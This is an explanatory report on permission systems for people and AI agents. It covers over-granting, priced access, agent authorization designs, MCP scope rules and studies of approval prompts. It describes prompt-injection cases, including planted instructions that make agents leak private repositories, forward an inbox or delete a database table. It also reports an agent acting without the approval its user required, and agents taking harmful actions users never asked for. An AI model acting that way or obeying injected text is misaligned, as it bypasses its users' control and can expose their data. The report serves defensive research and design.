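A permission that somebody probably won't need may still be worth granting. If misuse in the earlier example would cost $5,000 instead of $500,000, the expected cost of granting the permission would be 50 cents, compared with $10 for refusing it. The organisation should then agree with the manager and grant it, even though the employee has only a 5% chance of needing it. Much of the surplus that researchers found in GitHub's automated jobs was of this harmless kind, so a low usage ratio doesn't prove that the decision to grant was bad.

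Organisations also grant extra access to prepare for surprises. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, even security-conscious organisations grant far too much access so that people can always do their work and respond to the unexpected.

Refusing too much can also reduce security. In *Laissez-Faire Access Control*, Schneier quotes a paper's argument that people who can't reliably share files through the official system will find other ways, which rarely offer the same confidentiality or record-keeping. He also cites research at Dartmouth College that found it better to let people take the access they need and then audit what they did.

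Lampson made a similar case for accountability, arguing that locks do little to stop burglars, who are deterred mainly by the chance of going to jail. An organisation can be permissive if it can identify and punish whoever misuses access, or undo what they did. In the model, punishment lowers the chance of misuse and undoing the damage lowers the loss.

This argument is weaker when the harm can't be undone or the culprit can't be held to account. A bank can reverse a payment, but Drift's customers could not get their stolen records back by revoking the tokens. They also couldn't discipline the thieves as they might an employee. Accountability also requires somebody to read the logs, which hospitals found impractical.

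Lampson proposed keeping important data on a "green" machine that accepts input only from accountable sources, and using a separate "red" machine for everything else. But he acknowledged that nobody knew how to let users move information between the two without losing too much security.

Another objection is that the known cases may be unrepresentative. Researchers and companies that sell permission tools have more reason to publish evidence of widespread over-granting than evidence that a policy fits well. Successes are also harder to see, because a blocked attack may leave only a line in a log. The number of documented failures therefore doesn't show how often fine-grained permissions fail.

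Studies that check every item in a broad sample are less vulnerable to this bias, and some of them found less over-granting. Felt and colleagues found that nearly two-thirds of the Android apps they checked requested only permissions their code could use. The bias also matters less for comparisons within one system, such as the finding that Android's first-use prompts matched people's wishes far better than approval at installation.

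### Putting a price on access

If the people who grant or use access don't bear the losses, an organisation could charge them for the risk. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, suggested this for secret documents in 2004. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), JASON wanted the government to decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing each year, then increase sharing until the risk reached that level. The limit had to be above zero because every operation carries some risk.

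JASON had found that people were already avoiding the existing rules. The military treated video from Predator drones in Iraq as unclassified and protected it informally, and staff gave documents too low a classification to make them easier to carry between meetings.

Under JASON's proposal, employees would spend tokens on access. Parkinson and colleagues explain that one token stood for the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on a screen for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens. The Washington Times (2004) reported that JASON considered a paper copy riskier than a single viewing on a secure screen. Employees could get new tokens each year.

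In the earlier example, charging the manager's department $50 for the permission would align the manager's decision with the organisation's interests. But somebody has to work out that figure, and if they estimate a chance of misuse that is ten times too low, the price is $5 and the manager grants the permission as before. Lampson pointed out that organisations usually don't know the chance of a breach or what it would cost, and seldom try to estimate either.

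Other researchers worked out different ways to charge for access. MarketNet, an earlier system, gave users budgets of a special currency and let the owners of each resource set its price. *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) proposed a market to help an organisation determine how much risk to accept. A 2010 scheme charged only for exceptional access and punished people who used up their budgets.

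Salim and colleagues designed the most complete version, according to Parkinson and colleagues. Users paid each time they exercised a permission, from a budget that expired at the end of each period. Permissions outside their normal role cost extra, and the price was infinite if the combination would let one person do a task that the rules split between two. Users who ran out of budget could expect an audit, so they had a reason to choose the role with the least power.

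These schemes remained largely proposals, and Parkinson and colleagues describe several obstacles. Users would have to think about prices while trying to work, which takes the same limited attention as answering prompts. The organisation would have to price every task. People might use up their remaining budget before it expired, and prices would have little effect on anyone who wasn't worried about an audit.

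Budgets can discourage necessary access too. A nurse with few points left might hesitate to open a record that a patient's treatment requires. The hospital could let the nurse ask for more points, but whoever reviewed the request would have the same incentive to approve it as the manager in the example.

Secrecy News noted that JASON had not analysed the obstacles to a new system, or how the existing one served government agencies' political and bureaucratic interests. An official who benefits from keeping documents secret has little reason to adopt a system designed to share more of them.

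## What permission systems are proposed for AI agents?

An ordinary app makes requests that its developer programmed in advance, but an AI agent chooses its next action while it works. Whoever grants it access usually has to do so before anyone knows which operations the task will need. Researchers have proposed granting access later, more narrowly or for a shorter time. Commercial agents mostly rely on approval prompts or a second model that reviews actions.

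### How an agent gets access

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which agents run. The software around the model, called the runtime, sends it the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a file name or a recipient. The runtime carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished.

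The model can access files and accounts only through tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a program called an MCP server offers tools for a service such as GitHub or a database. The server needs a credential, such as a password or an access token. Parkinson and colleagues explain that users can delegate their own access to the agent, or an organisation can give the agent a separate account. In both cases, whoever issues the credential sets its permissions at that time, and the model cannot see them.

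A service normally checks only the credential. Suppose an employee gives a task to an agent, which passes part of it to a second agent that queries a company database. The database can identify the account making the query, but not who asked for what. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) compares this to the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them, as the compiler did when it overwrote its billing file. Attackers can exploit this gap through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in an email, web page or other text that the agent will read.

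### Two tools needed, forty granted

The coding assistant from the first section needed two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues, but its classic GitHub token gave it access to about 40, 16 of which could make changes. If the user has 50 repositories and every tool works on each, the token allows about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository (40 × 50). The task needs two of these, or about 0.1%, while 800 can make changes.

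Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the company Invariant Labs, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A fine-grained token limited to reading one repository would have prevented this. But the user would have to create a new token whenever a task needed write access or a different repository, while the classic token works for every task.

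### Who writes the rules

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems proposed since 2024 that let a user's wishes shape an agent's permissions. It classifies them by how users express a policy, how software turns that policy into rules, and how the software enforces those rules. The table gives an invented rule for the coding assistant under each main design, including some that the survey does not cover.

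| Design | Sample rule | Who writes the policy | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Ask before posting a comment | The user, one action at a time | The agent's runtime |
| Standing rules | Allow listing issues if the repository is A | A user, developer, company or model | A checker between the agent and its tools |
| Permissions from the task | This token can only read issues in A | Software, based on the user's request | Usually the service |
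| Data tracking | Text from private repositories cannot go into public ones | Usually the system's designers | Software that follows the data |
| Sandbox | Programs can write only to the project folder | Whoever installs the agent | The operating system or a container |
| Leases with a budget | Borrow write access to A for up to 20 minutes | The owner sets limits and the agent makes requests | The software that issues credentials |

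### Standing rules that change during a task

Approval prompts require no policy in advance, but the user has to be there to answer them. *Progent* instead checks each call against a list of rules about tools and their arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. One of the rules amounts to this:

`allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"`

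The user's name on Slack is Alice. The agent can send her messages there but cannot write to anyone else. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and updates them as the agent learns more. In the example, the agent can initially only search for the email. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent emails, sent to the user on Slack, so the model proposes adding three tools for that. Progent then compares the calls that the old and new policies allow:

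automatic update: calls allowed by new policy ⊆ calls allowed by old policy

Adding the three tools fails this test, so it needs approval. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, limiting messages to that name passes the test and takes effect automatically. If one of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, the model might propose permission to send email, but it cannot add that permission without approval.

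Somebody still has to tell the legitimate request for Slack from the malicious request for email. Both come from text in the user's inbox, and the comparison shows only that each would widen the policy. The user can review such requests or set Progent to accept or refuse all of them. A company can also add fixed rules that the model's rules cannot override, much as Android's neverallow rules limit the rules phone makers can add.

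### Permissions taken from the task

Standing rules can let an agent do more than the user asked for. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $500 payment limit, which would still let an agent pay $499 when the user told it to pay $100.

A credential made for one task can close some of that gap. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers listed the actions and resources that each test task required, and the service checked every request against that list, which the agent could not extend. Outside an experiment, a person or a program would have to write such a list for every task.

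MiniScope, one of the systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes that an agent's plan requires, and the user approves it. In simplified form, the calculation is:

choose the cheapest set of scopes that permits every planned call

There may be no single smallest set of scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Google often lists several scopes for the same call, any one of which is enough. Suppose one scope lets an agent read everything in a calendar, and another lets it read and edit events but not settings. Both permit listing events, and neither is narrower than the other, so the choice depends on the weight somebody assigns to each. MiniScope also can't choose a scope narrower than the provider offers.

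Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, has no scopes for the user to approve. It treats the request itself as permission for exactly the operations it implies. Suppose a user with accounts at two banks, Citi and Chase, writes "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". Chase's software translates the request into the call it should expect:

`Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)/4)`

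Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. If the agent tries to send $101, or $100 to somebody else, Chase asks the user. The structured requests in OAuth's 2023 extension can also name an amount and a recipient. But Sharma and colleagues object that each call would need its own approval, and that nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance.

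This precision requires each service to receive the user's request and have a language model that can translate it correctly. The user must also state the task unambiguously. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to cause extra questions rather than wrong payments, because PAuth refuses anything that doesn't match.

### Following the data

Some harm comes from combining actions that are each allowed. An assistant may need to read a private repository and post in a public one, and an attacker only has to make it copy private text into the public one. Some systems therefore label data by how private it is or whether its source can be trusted, and check the label before a tool uses the data.

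CaMeL, published in 2025, divides the work between separate models and restricts how data from untrusted sources can reach sensitive operations. Its policy is built into the system, so individual users can't change it. Michael and Roesner illustrate the drawback of fixed policies with a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would be too strict for a customer of a specialist travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport. A later system, PRUDENTIA, lets users override the default policy but asks them on every query.

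### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and networks an agent can reach, whatever the model decides. Some products, such as Nvidia's NemoClaw, run an existing agent inside one. Pirch and colleagues contrast sandboxes with the security instructions that agents keep in their own text files. Those instructions only guide the model, and text it reads later can override them.

Pirch and colleagues tested NemoClaw and three other agents, including OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four agents, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. The researchers thought established operating system techniques could fix many of the flaws, but found that running these agents securely took detailed knowledge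 and careful configuration. Many SELinux administrators likewise lacked detailed knowledge of their system and did not configure it carefully.

A sandbox is also a poor fit for online accounts. If the coding assistant's sandbox allows a connection to GitHub, the assistant can use it to access every repository its token covers. Java developers who moved to containers had a similar problem with plugins.

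### Borrowing permissions from a budget

Parkinson and colleagues propose charging agents for access, as JASON and others had proposed for people. An agent can compare prices at every step without getting tired, and its budget can refill continuously instead of expiring at the end of a period. But the threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so software has to enforce the budget.

Under this proposal, the agent permanently holds a few permissions and borrows others within limits set by its owner. Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is:

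cost per minute = total weight of borrowed permissions ÷ (1 − p)

Here p measures how close the agent is to a forbidden combination of three things: untrusted text, private data, and a way to send information out or change something. With one of them present, p is 1/3 and the agent spends 1.5 times the weight. With two present, it spends three times the weight, and the software blocks the third no matter how much the agent would spend.

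In a worked example, the coding assistant has already read an issue in a public repository, which is untrusted text because anyone can write one. It borrows permission to read that repository's code, which uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute, and takes six minutes to find out why a build fails. It then adds write access. Together the two permissions would use 4 × 3 = 12 units a minute, which the surcharge raises to 14. After six more minutes it returns both, having used 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units from a budget of 600. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

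In another part of the example, a hidden instruction makes the agent collect private repositories. The agent gets read access to eight before its remaining budget is too small for another. The budget limits how much it can read, while the ban on the forbidden combination stops it from publishing the code. The ban continues after the agent loses access to the repositories, because their contents may still be in the model's context. It would also block a user who legitimately wanted to publish some private code, unless the owner approved an exception.

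Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and have not tested whether agents would respond to prices. Their most demanding assumption is that the agent can act only through credentials the system has issued and counted. Actions taken through a tool server with its own powerful password would not count against the budget.

### How much access do tool servers request?

Such servers are common, at least for databases. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the permissions that 254 public MCP servers requested in their setup material with the operations in their code. They sorted both into three levels: reading, changing data, and administration. Of the 254 servers, 207 (81.5%) requested a higher level than their code needed. Forty-seven servers explicitly requested full control, but 31 of them only read and added records.

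These figures describe published instructions, which people who install a server can ignore. The comparison also leaves out queries that users configure later, which may need more access. But because it has only three levels of access, it misses some unneeded access. For example, a server that reads one table but has permission to read all of them counts as a perfect fit.

Developers could avoid excess permissions by giving each server its own limited database account, but this requires coordinating the server, its installation and the database. Many servers accept an existing login instead. In a demonstration, Ma and colleagues used malicious text to make a reporting server delete a table of names and email addresses. The server was supposed only to read data, but the database allowed the deletion because the server's login had administrator permissions.

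Their remedy, also called MAP, assigns each server a maximum level, such as `READONLY` for the reporting server. Software outside the server checks each command before it reaches the database and blocks any above that level, even if the login permits it. MAP preserved normal operation on 123 servers but cut the typical number of queries per second by 13.6%. It does not control which tables a server reads, so it would not stop the reporting server from leaking customer records.

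Other surveys measured whether servers check who is calling. This is a different problem from excess permissions, but narrow scopes do little good on a server that lets anyone use its tools. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that about 41% of 7,973 live servers offered their tools without authentication. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth, although some of those used keys or fixed tokens. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports flaws in how 46% of 6,137 servers authorised callers.

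*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) found network operations in 1,438 of 2,562 MCP applications and file operations in 613. These counts show how much access the programs have, but some of that access is necessary, such as network access for a web search tool.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), published on 28 July, contains the current rules on scopes. Servers don't have to support authorization. Those that do should follow the rules if they are reached over the web, but servers that communicate directly with a program on the same computer should get their credentials from local settings. The scope rules therefore don't cover a local database server that reads its password from a settings file.

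Where the rules apply, a server should specify which scopes a request needs, and the agent's software should request those. If the server specifies none, the software requests every scope on the server's published list. When a later action needs more access, the server should specify the missing scopes, and the software should request them along with all those it requested before.

Suppose an agent reads files on Monday, edits one on Tuesday and changes a setting on Wednesday. By Wednesday its token covers all three kinds of access. Carrying the old scopes forward prevents the new token from breaking work that depends on them. The Agentic AI Foundation also notes that long tasks may need more permissions as new information arrives. But the specification describes no step for giving up a scope the agent has finished with.

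Model Context Protocol's draft security guidance defends requesting every permission scope a server lists, on the ground that general-purpose software lacks the information to choose among them, so the user and the service can decide on the consent screen. The list is supposed to contain only the scopes that basic functions need. The guidance warns about servers that list every scope, because a stolen token would then give access to everything. It also recommends that servers request related scopes along with the necessary ones, to reduce the number of prompts. Android's permission groups reduced prompts in much the same way, until Google tightened them.

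Microsoft recommended in July 2026 that each agent have its own identity with a specific scope, according to Parkinson and colleagues. Microsoft's *MCP02* says that permissions for MCP servers tend to grow and are rarely reduced, and advises companies to define narrow roles and make permissions expire. A separate identity lets a company withdraw an agent's access without affecting an employee's, but it does not by itself keep the agent's access narrow. Cloud programs already have their own accounts, and most of the programs Microsoft counted in 2023 had permissions they were not using.

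### How products differ from the proposals

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Four relied at least partly on asking the user to decide about actions, compared with three of the 21 proposals. More than half of the proposals tried to reduce the work of setting a policy, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the task.

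When the products did not ask the user for approval, they usually had a language model review the action instead, and users could not always control this review. Claude's chatbot let users mark a tool "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it once created an email draft without asking, then explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers found no way to prevent this except by blocking the tool. Codex's automatic review was off by default, but once turned on, it applied to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, where it opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.

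Most of the products let users change their permissions later, but only six of the 21 research proposals clearly allowed users to change or withdraw a permission. Two of those six, including MiniScope, allowed it only between sessions. Two other proposals learned from a user's past answers but offered no way to undo what they had learned.

Claude Cowork was an exception among the products. Once a user had given it access to a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the app. A new session started without that access, but reopening an old session restored it. The only ways they found to remove it permanently were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to uninstall the app. The researchers could test these products only from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since.

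Being able to revoke permissions matters less if they end with the task, as they do in PAuth. But a session that someone can reopen weeks later may still have permissions they have forgotten about, like the OAuth grants that remained active after people lost interest in an app.

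## How well do people control agents through approvals and rules?

Approval prompts protect users only if users reject bad actions. Standing rules, which are decisions made in advance, protect them only if the rules handle those actions correctly. In 2026 Anthropic published records of how people answer prompts from its coding agent, Claude Code. It also tested how often people notice a dangerous command, and other researchers tested the rules people write.

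### What programmers approve

Claude Code edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer, and it originally asked permission before doing either. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

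As on Android, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But people approve plans less often, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve commands without reading the prompts. The difference is some evidence of that, though programmers may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Commands are also harder to judge than plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how common such accidents are.

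Many users reduced the number of approval prompts by writing broad rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. In Anthropic's words, "5% allow any shell command outright". Another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any Python program, including one Claude has just written, and so permits almost anything. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave Claude almost complete access if these are percentages of all active users, or about half did if they are percentages of the rule writers.

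Others skipped the checks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had either used this bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. SELinux administrators had also installed broad rules or stopped enforcement when the narrow rules interfered with their work.

Programmers describe their own habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

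Of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If so, people who refuse few requests overall could still be deciding carefully about the few that matter. But these answers are self-reported, and the study did not record what people clicked.

Experienced users approve individual actions less often but interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of Claude's turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary.

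Interruptions are good evidence that people are watching the agent, but not that they catch dangerous actions. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

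### One dangerous command

To find out whether people notice a dangerous prompt, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers were told it was a coding study and worked in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command.

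The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
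| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer stopped alone.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is more direct evidence of habituation than the Android studies offered. It would be stronger if Anthropic had said how it chose when to make the swap, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why about five in six people approved the dangerous command even early on.

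The testers had no work of their own to lose, and people who assume that nothing on a test machine matters have little reason to read each command. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People may therefore catch well over 14% of dangerous commands on their own computers, but the test didn't measure that. The setting also favoured the automated reviewer, which checks commands just as closely when the stakes are low. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during sessions, because they were just as low at the start.

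Anthropic's account of the experiment also omits how many safe commands each side refused. This matters because a reviewer could have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands by blocking everything, which would have made it useless in practice.

Anthropic has some evidence from real work, where users had something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

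Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

The programmer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. But Willison (2026) pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worried more about prompt injection, and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's report that none of 720 such attacks had succeeded against its newest models in auto mode.

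Willison gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download command is malicious and steals the user's data. Willison could not see how any reviewer would catch this, since the command looks like an ordinary step in the task. He preferred to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm, which would protect users even if nobody noticed the attack.

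### When people write their own rules

People who approve too much while they are busy might do better by deciding in advance what to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

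One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model approved eight necessary actions and left the other ten for people to decide, including all seven that overreached. The third group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule could allow the action, require approval each time, or forbid it. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

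| Result | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the order and type of action, the rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model reviewing first, but only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

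People were initially assigned to groups at random, but Yan later recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone because it was too small. Leaving out these later recruits makes the gaps slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points, so they did not create the result, though only 16 rule writers remain in that check.

The rules did little because most of them left the decision until the agent asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people who wrote rules faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 produced prompts, and people approved 133 of them, which made up most of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

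It is less clear why rule writers approved more when prompted. The people who most distrusted an action may have chosen "never" and so not been asked about it, but that can't easily explain the whole gap. If rule writers had been asked about the 46 actions that their rules settled automatically and had refused them all, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything by hand. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already taken care of the risk, though Yan did not test this.

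Choosing "ask" for spending was reasonable because some purchases were necessary, such as a $35 ride to the airport. "Never" would have blocked these, and "allow" would have also permitted the lounge pass. A rule with a spending limit or a list of approved recipients might have worked better than the four broad categories. But even for private information, where every action in the simulation overreached, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They could not have known that they would never need to grant this access.

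People also approved some actions they had earlier opposed. Before the simulation, participants said what an assistant should do in eight situations. In 56 cases, a rule writer was later asked to approve an action they had said it should never take, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

All three groups reported feeling in control, including the one that blocked the least. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly found that 36 people supervising a coding agent were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. A user's sense of control is therefore a poor measure of how well a permission system works.

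### Why one group caught 60% and another 14%

People who approved each action in Yan's study blocked about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught about 14% of the dangerous commands. The testers' lack of real stakes can't fully explain the gap, because Yan's participants didn't have their own money or messages at risk either.

Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", whereas Anthropic's testers were doing a coding task that the prompts interrupted. Unwanted actions were also much more common in Yan's simulation, at seven in 18, so participants soon had reason to expect another. A tester who had approved 50 harmless prompts had reason to think the next would be harmless too.

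Yan's prompts were also easier to understand. They described each action in plain language, such as "Read your recent bank transactions", and participants could compare this with a short list of things they had asked for. Someone reading a shell command has to work out what it does before deciding whether they want it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so a prompt that describes only this last step gives no sign of a problem.

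People approved 55% of the unsafe actions when they saw an ordinary approval prompt. They approved 43% when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and 33% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The rate fell to 24% when the prompt also summarised the consequence, for example by stating that the attachment contained the full invoice data. The difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance, but the overall decline suggests that people miss many unsafe actions because the prompt leaves out information they need.

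Better prompts took longer to answer. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the summary. People also approved fewer legitimate actions with the summary, 86% rather than 92%. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take a programmer 55 minutes, so detailed prompts are practical only if the agent asks rarely.

Asking people less often does not guarantee better answers. In Yan's study, people who had a model handle routine actions saw 10 prompts instead of 18 but blocked slightly less overreach. That difference may be due to chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

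The studies also counted different things as mistakes. Yan's study counted phoning the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, but 88% of participants asked to approve each action allowed it. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the overreach. Many of them may have welcomed the call, while nobody would want a command that wrecks their computer. The two studies' results therefore aren't directly comparable, and a company can't take either figure as the rate at which its own staff would catch mistakes.

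### Learning from earlier choices

Software could reduce the number of prompts by predicting the user's answers, as Wijesekera and colleagues did for Android apps. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. For each kind of data, participants could always allow sharing, allow it once, refuse it once or refuse it permanently.

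In a quarter of the questions, the agent mistakenly asked for data that the task did not require. People were more cautious in these cases. The share of participants who never chose "always share" was 17.2% for the correct requests and 25.6% for the questions with mistakes. This comparison overstates the change, because fewer questions had mistakes and people therefore had fewer chances to choose "always share". The change in refusals is more convincing, because the share who never chose a permanent refusal fell from 32% to 21.2% even though people had fewer chances to refuse.

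Participants had to recognise the mistake first. They shared data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed a task required it, and about 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it didn't. The study also compared different kinds of request, so it doesn't show whether one bad experience makes people warier of an agent for weeks afterward.

Wu and colleagues then combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people to predict permanent choices. The program was right 85.1% of the time. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but they covered only 25.9% of requests, and the program would have had to ask about the rest.

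The program performed poorly for new users, with an accuracy of 66.9% when it had no earlier answers from a person. Always predicting "share" would have been right 69% of the time, because people had chosen to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions. Once a person had answered one to four questions, accuracy rose to 77.7%.

Real requests may be harder to predict, because the test left out all "just this once" answers, which made up more than half of answers. Wrongly sharing data also matters more than wrongly withholding it, and even with full histories, the program would have shared data in about 15% of the cases where people had refused permanently (roughly 350 of 2,319).

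A program can accurately predict what users will approve and still make bad decisions. Participants often shared data that the task did not need, and a program that learns from them will do the same. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a lasting preference. Claude Code users approved 97% of prompts, so a program that approved everything would match their answers 97% of the time.

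## Can software set and check narrow permissions for agents better than people?

Software can base permission decisions on the task itself rather than on users' past approvals. Researchers have tested it on three jobs that people did badly: predicting which permissions a task needs, choosing a tool no more powerful than necessary, and deciding whether to allow an action. Software has most clearly outperformed people at the third, but its accuracy depends heavily on how clearly someone has stated what the agent may do.

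### Predicting what a task needs

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests whether a small language model can predict which permissions an office task needs from the task's description. The 600 tasks were set in an invented company with six departments. Each came with the smallest set of permissions it needed, out of 15 such as reading the database or emailing outsiders. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission had a risk weight from 1 to 3, and the 15 weights added up to 31.

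| How the agent gets permissions | Average weight granted per task | Reduction | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, always | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Department's role | 22.4 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Prediction from the task | 4.9 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Only what both role and prediction allow | 4.9 | 84.4% | 23% |

The predicted permissions had an average weight of 4.9, of which only about 0.5 was unnecessary. But roughly one task in five could not finish without further permission. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that in a usable system, fewer than 10% of tasks should need further permission and at least 90% of the permissions granted should be necessary. No version met both conditions.

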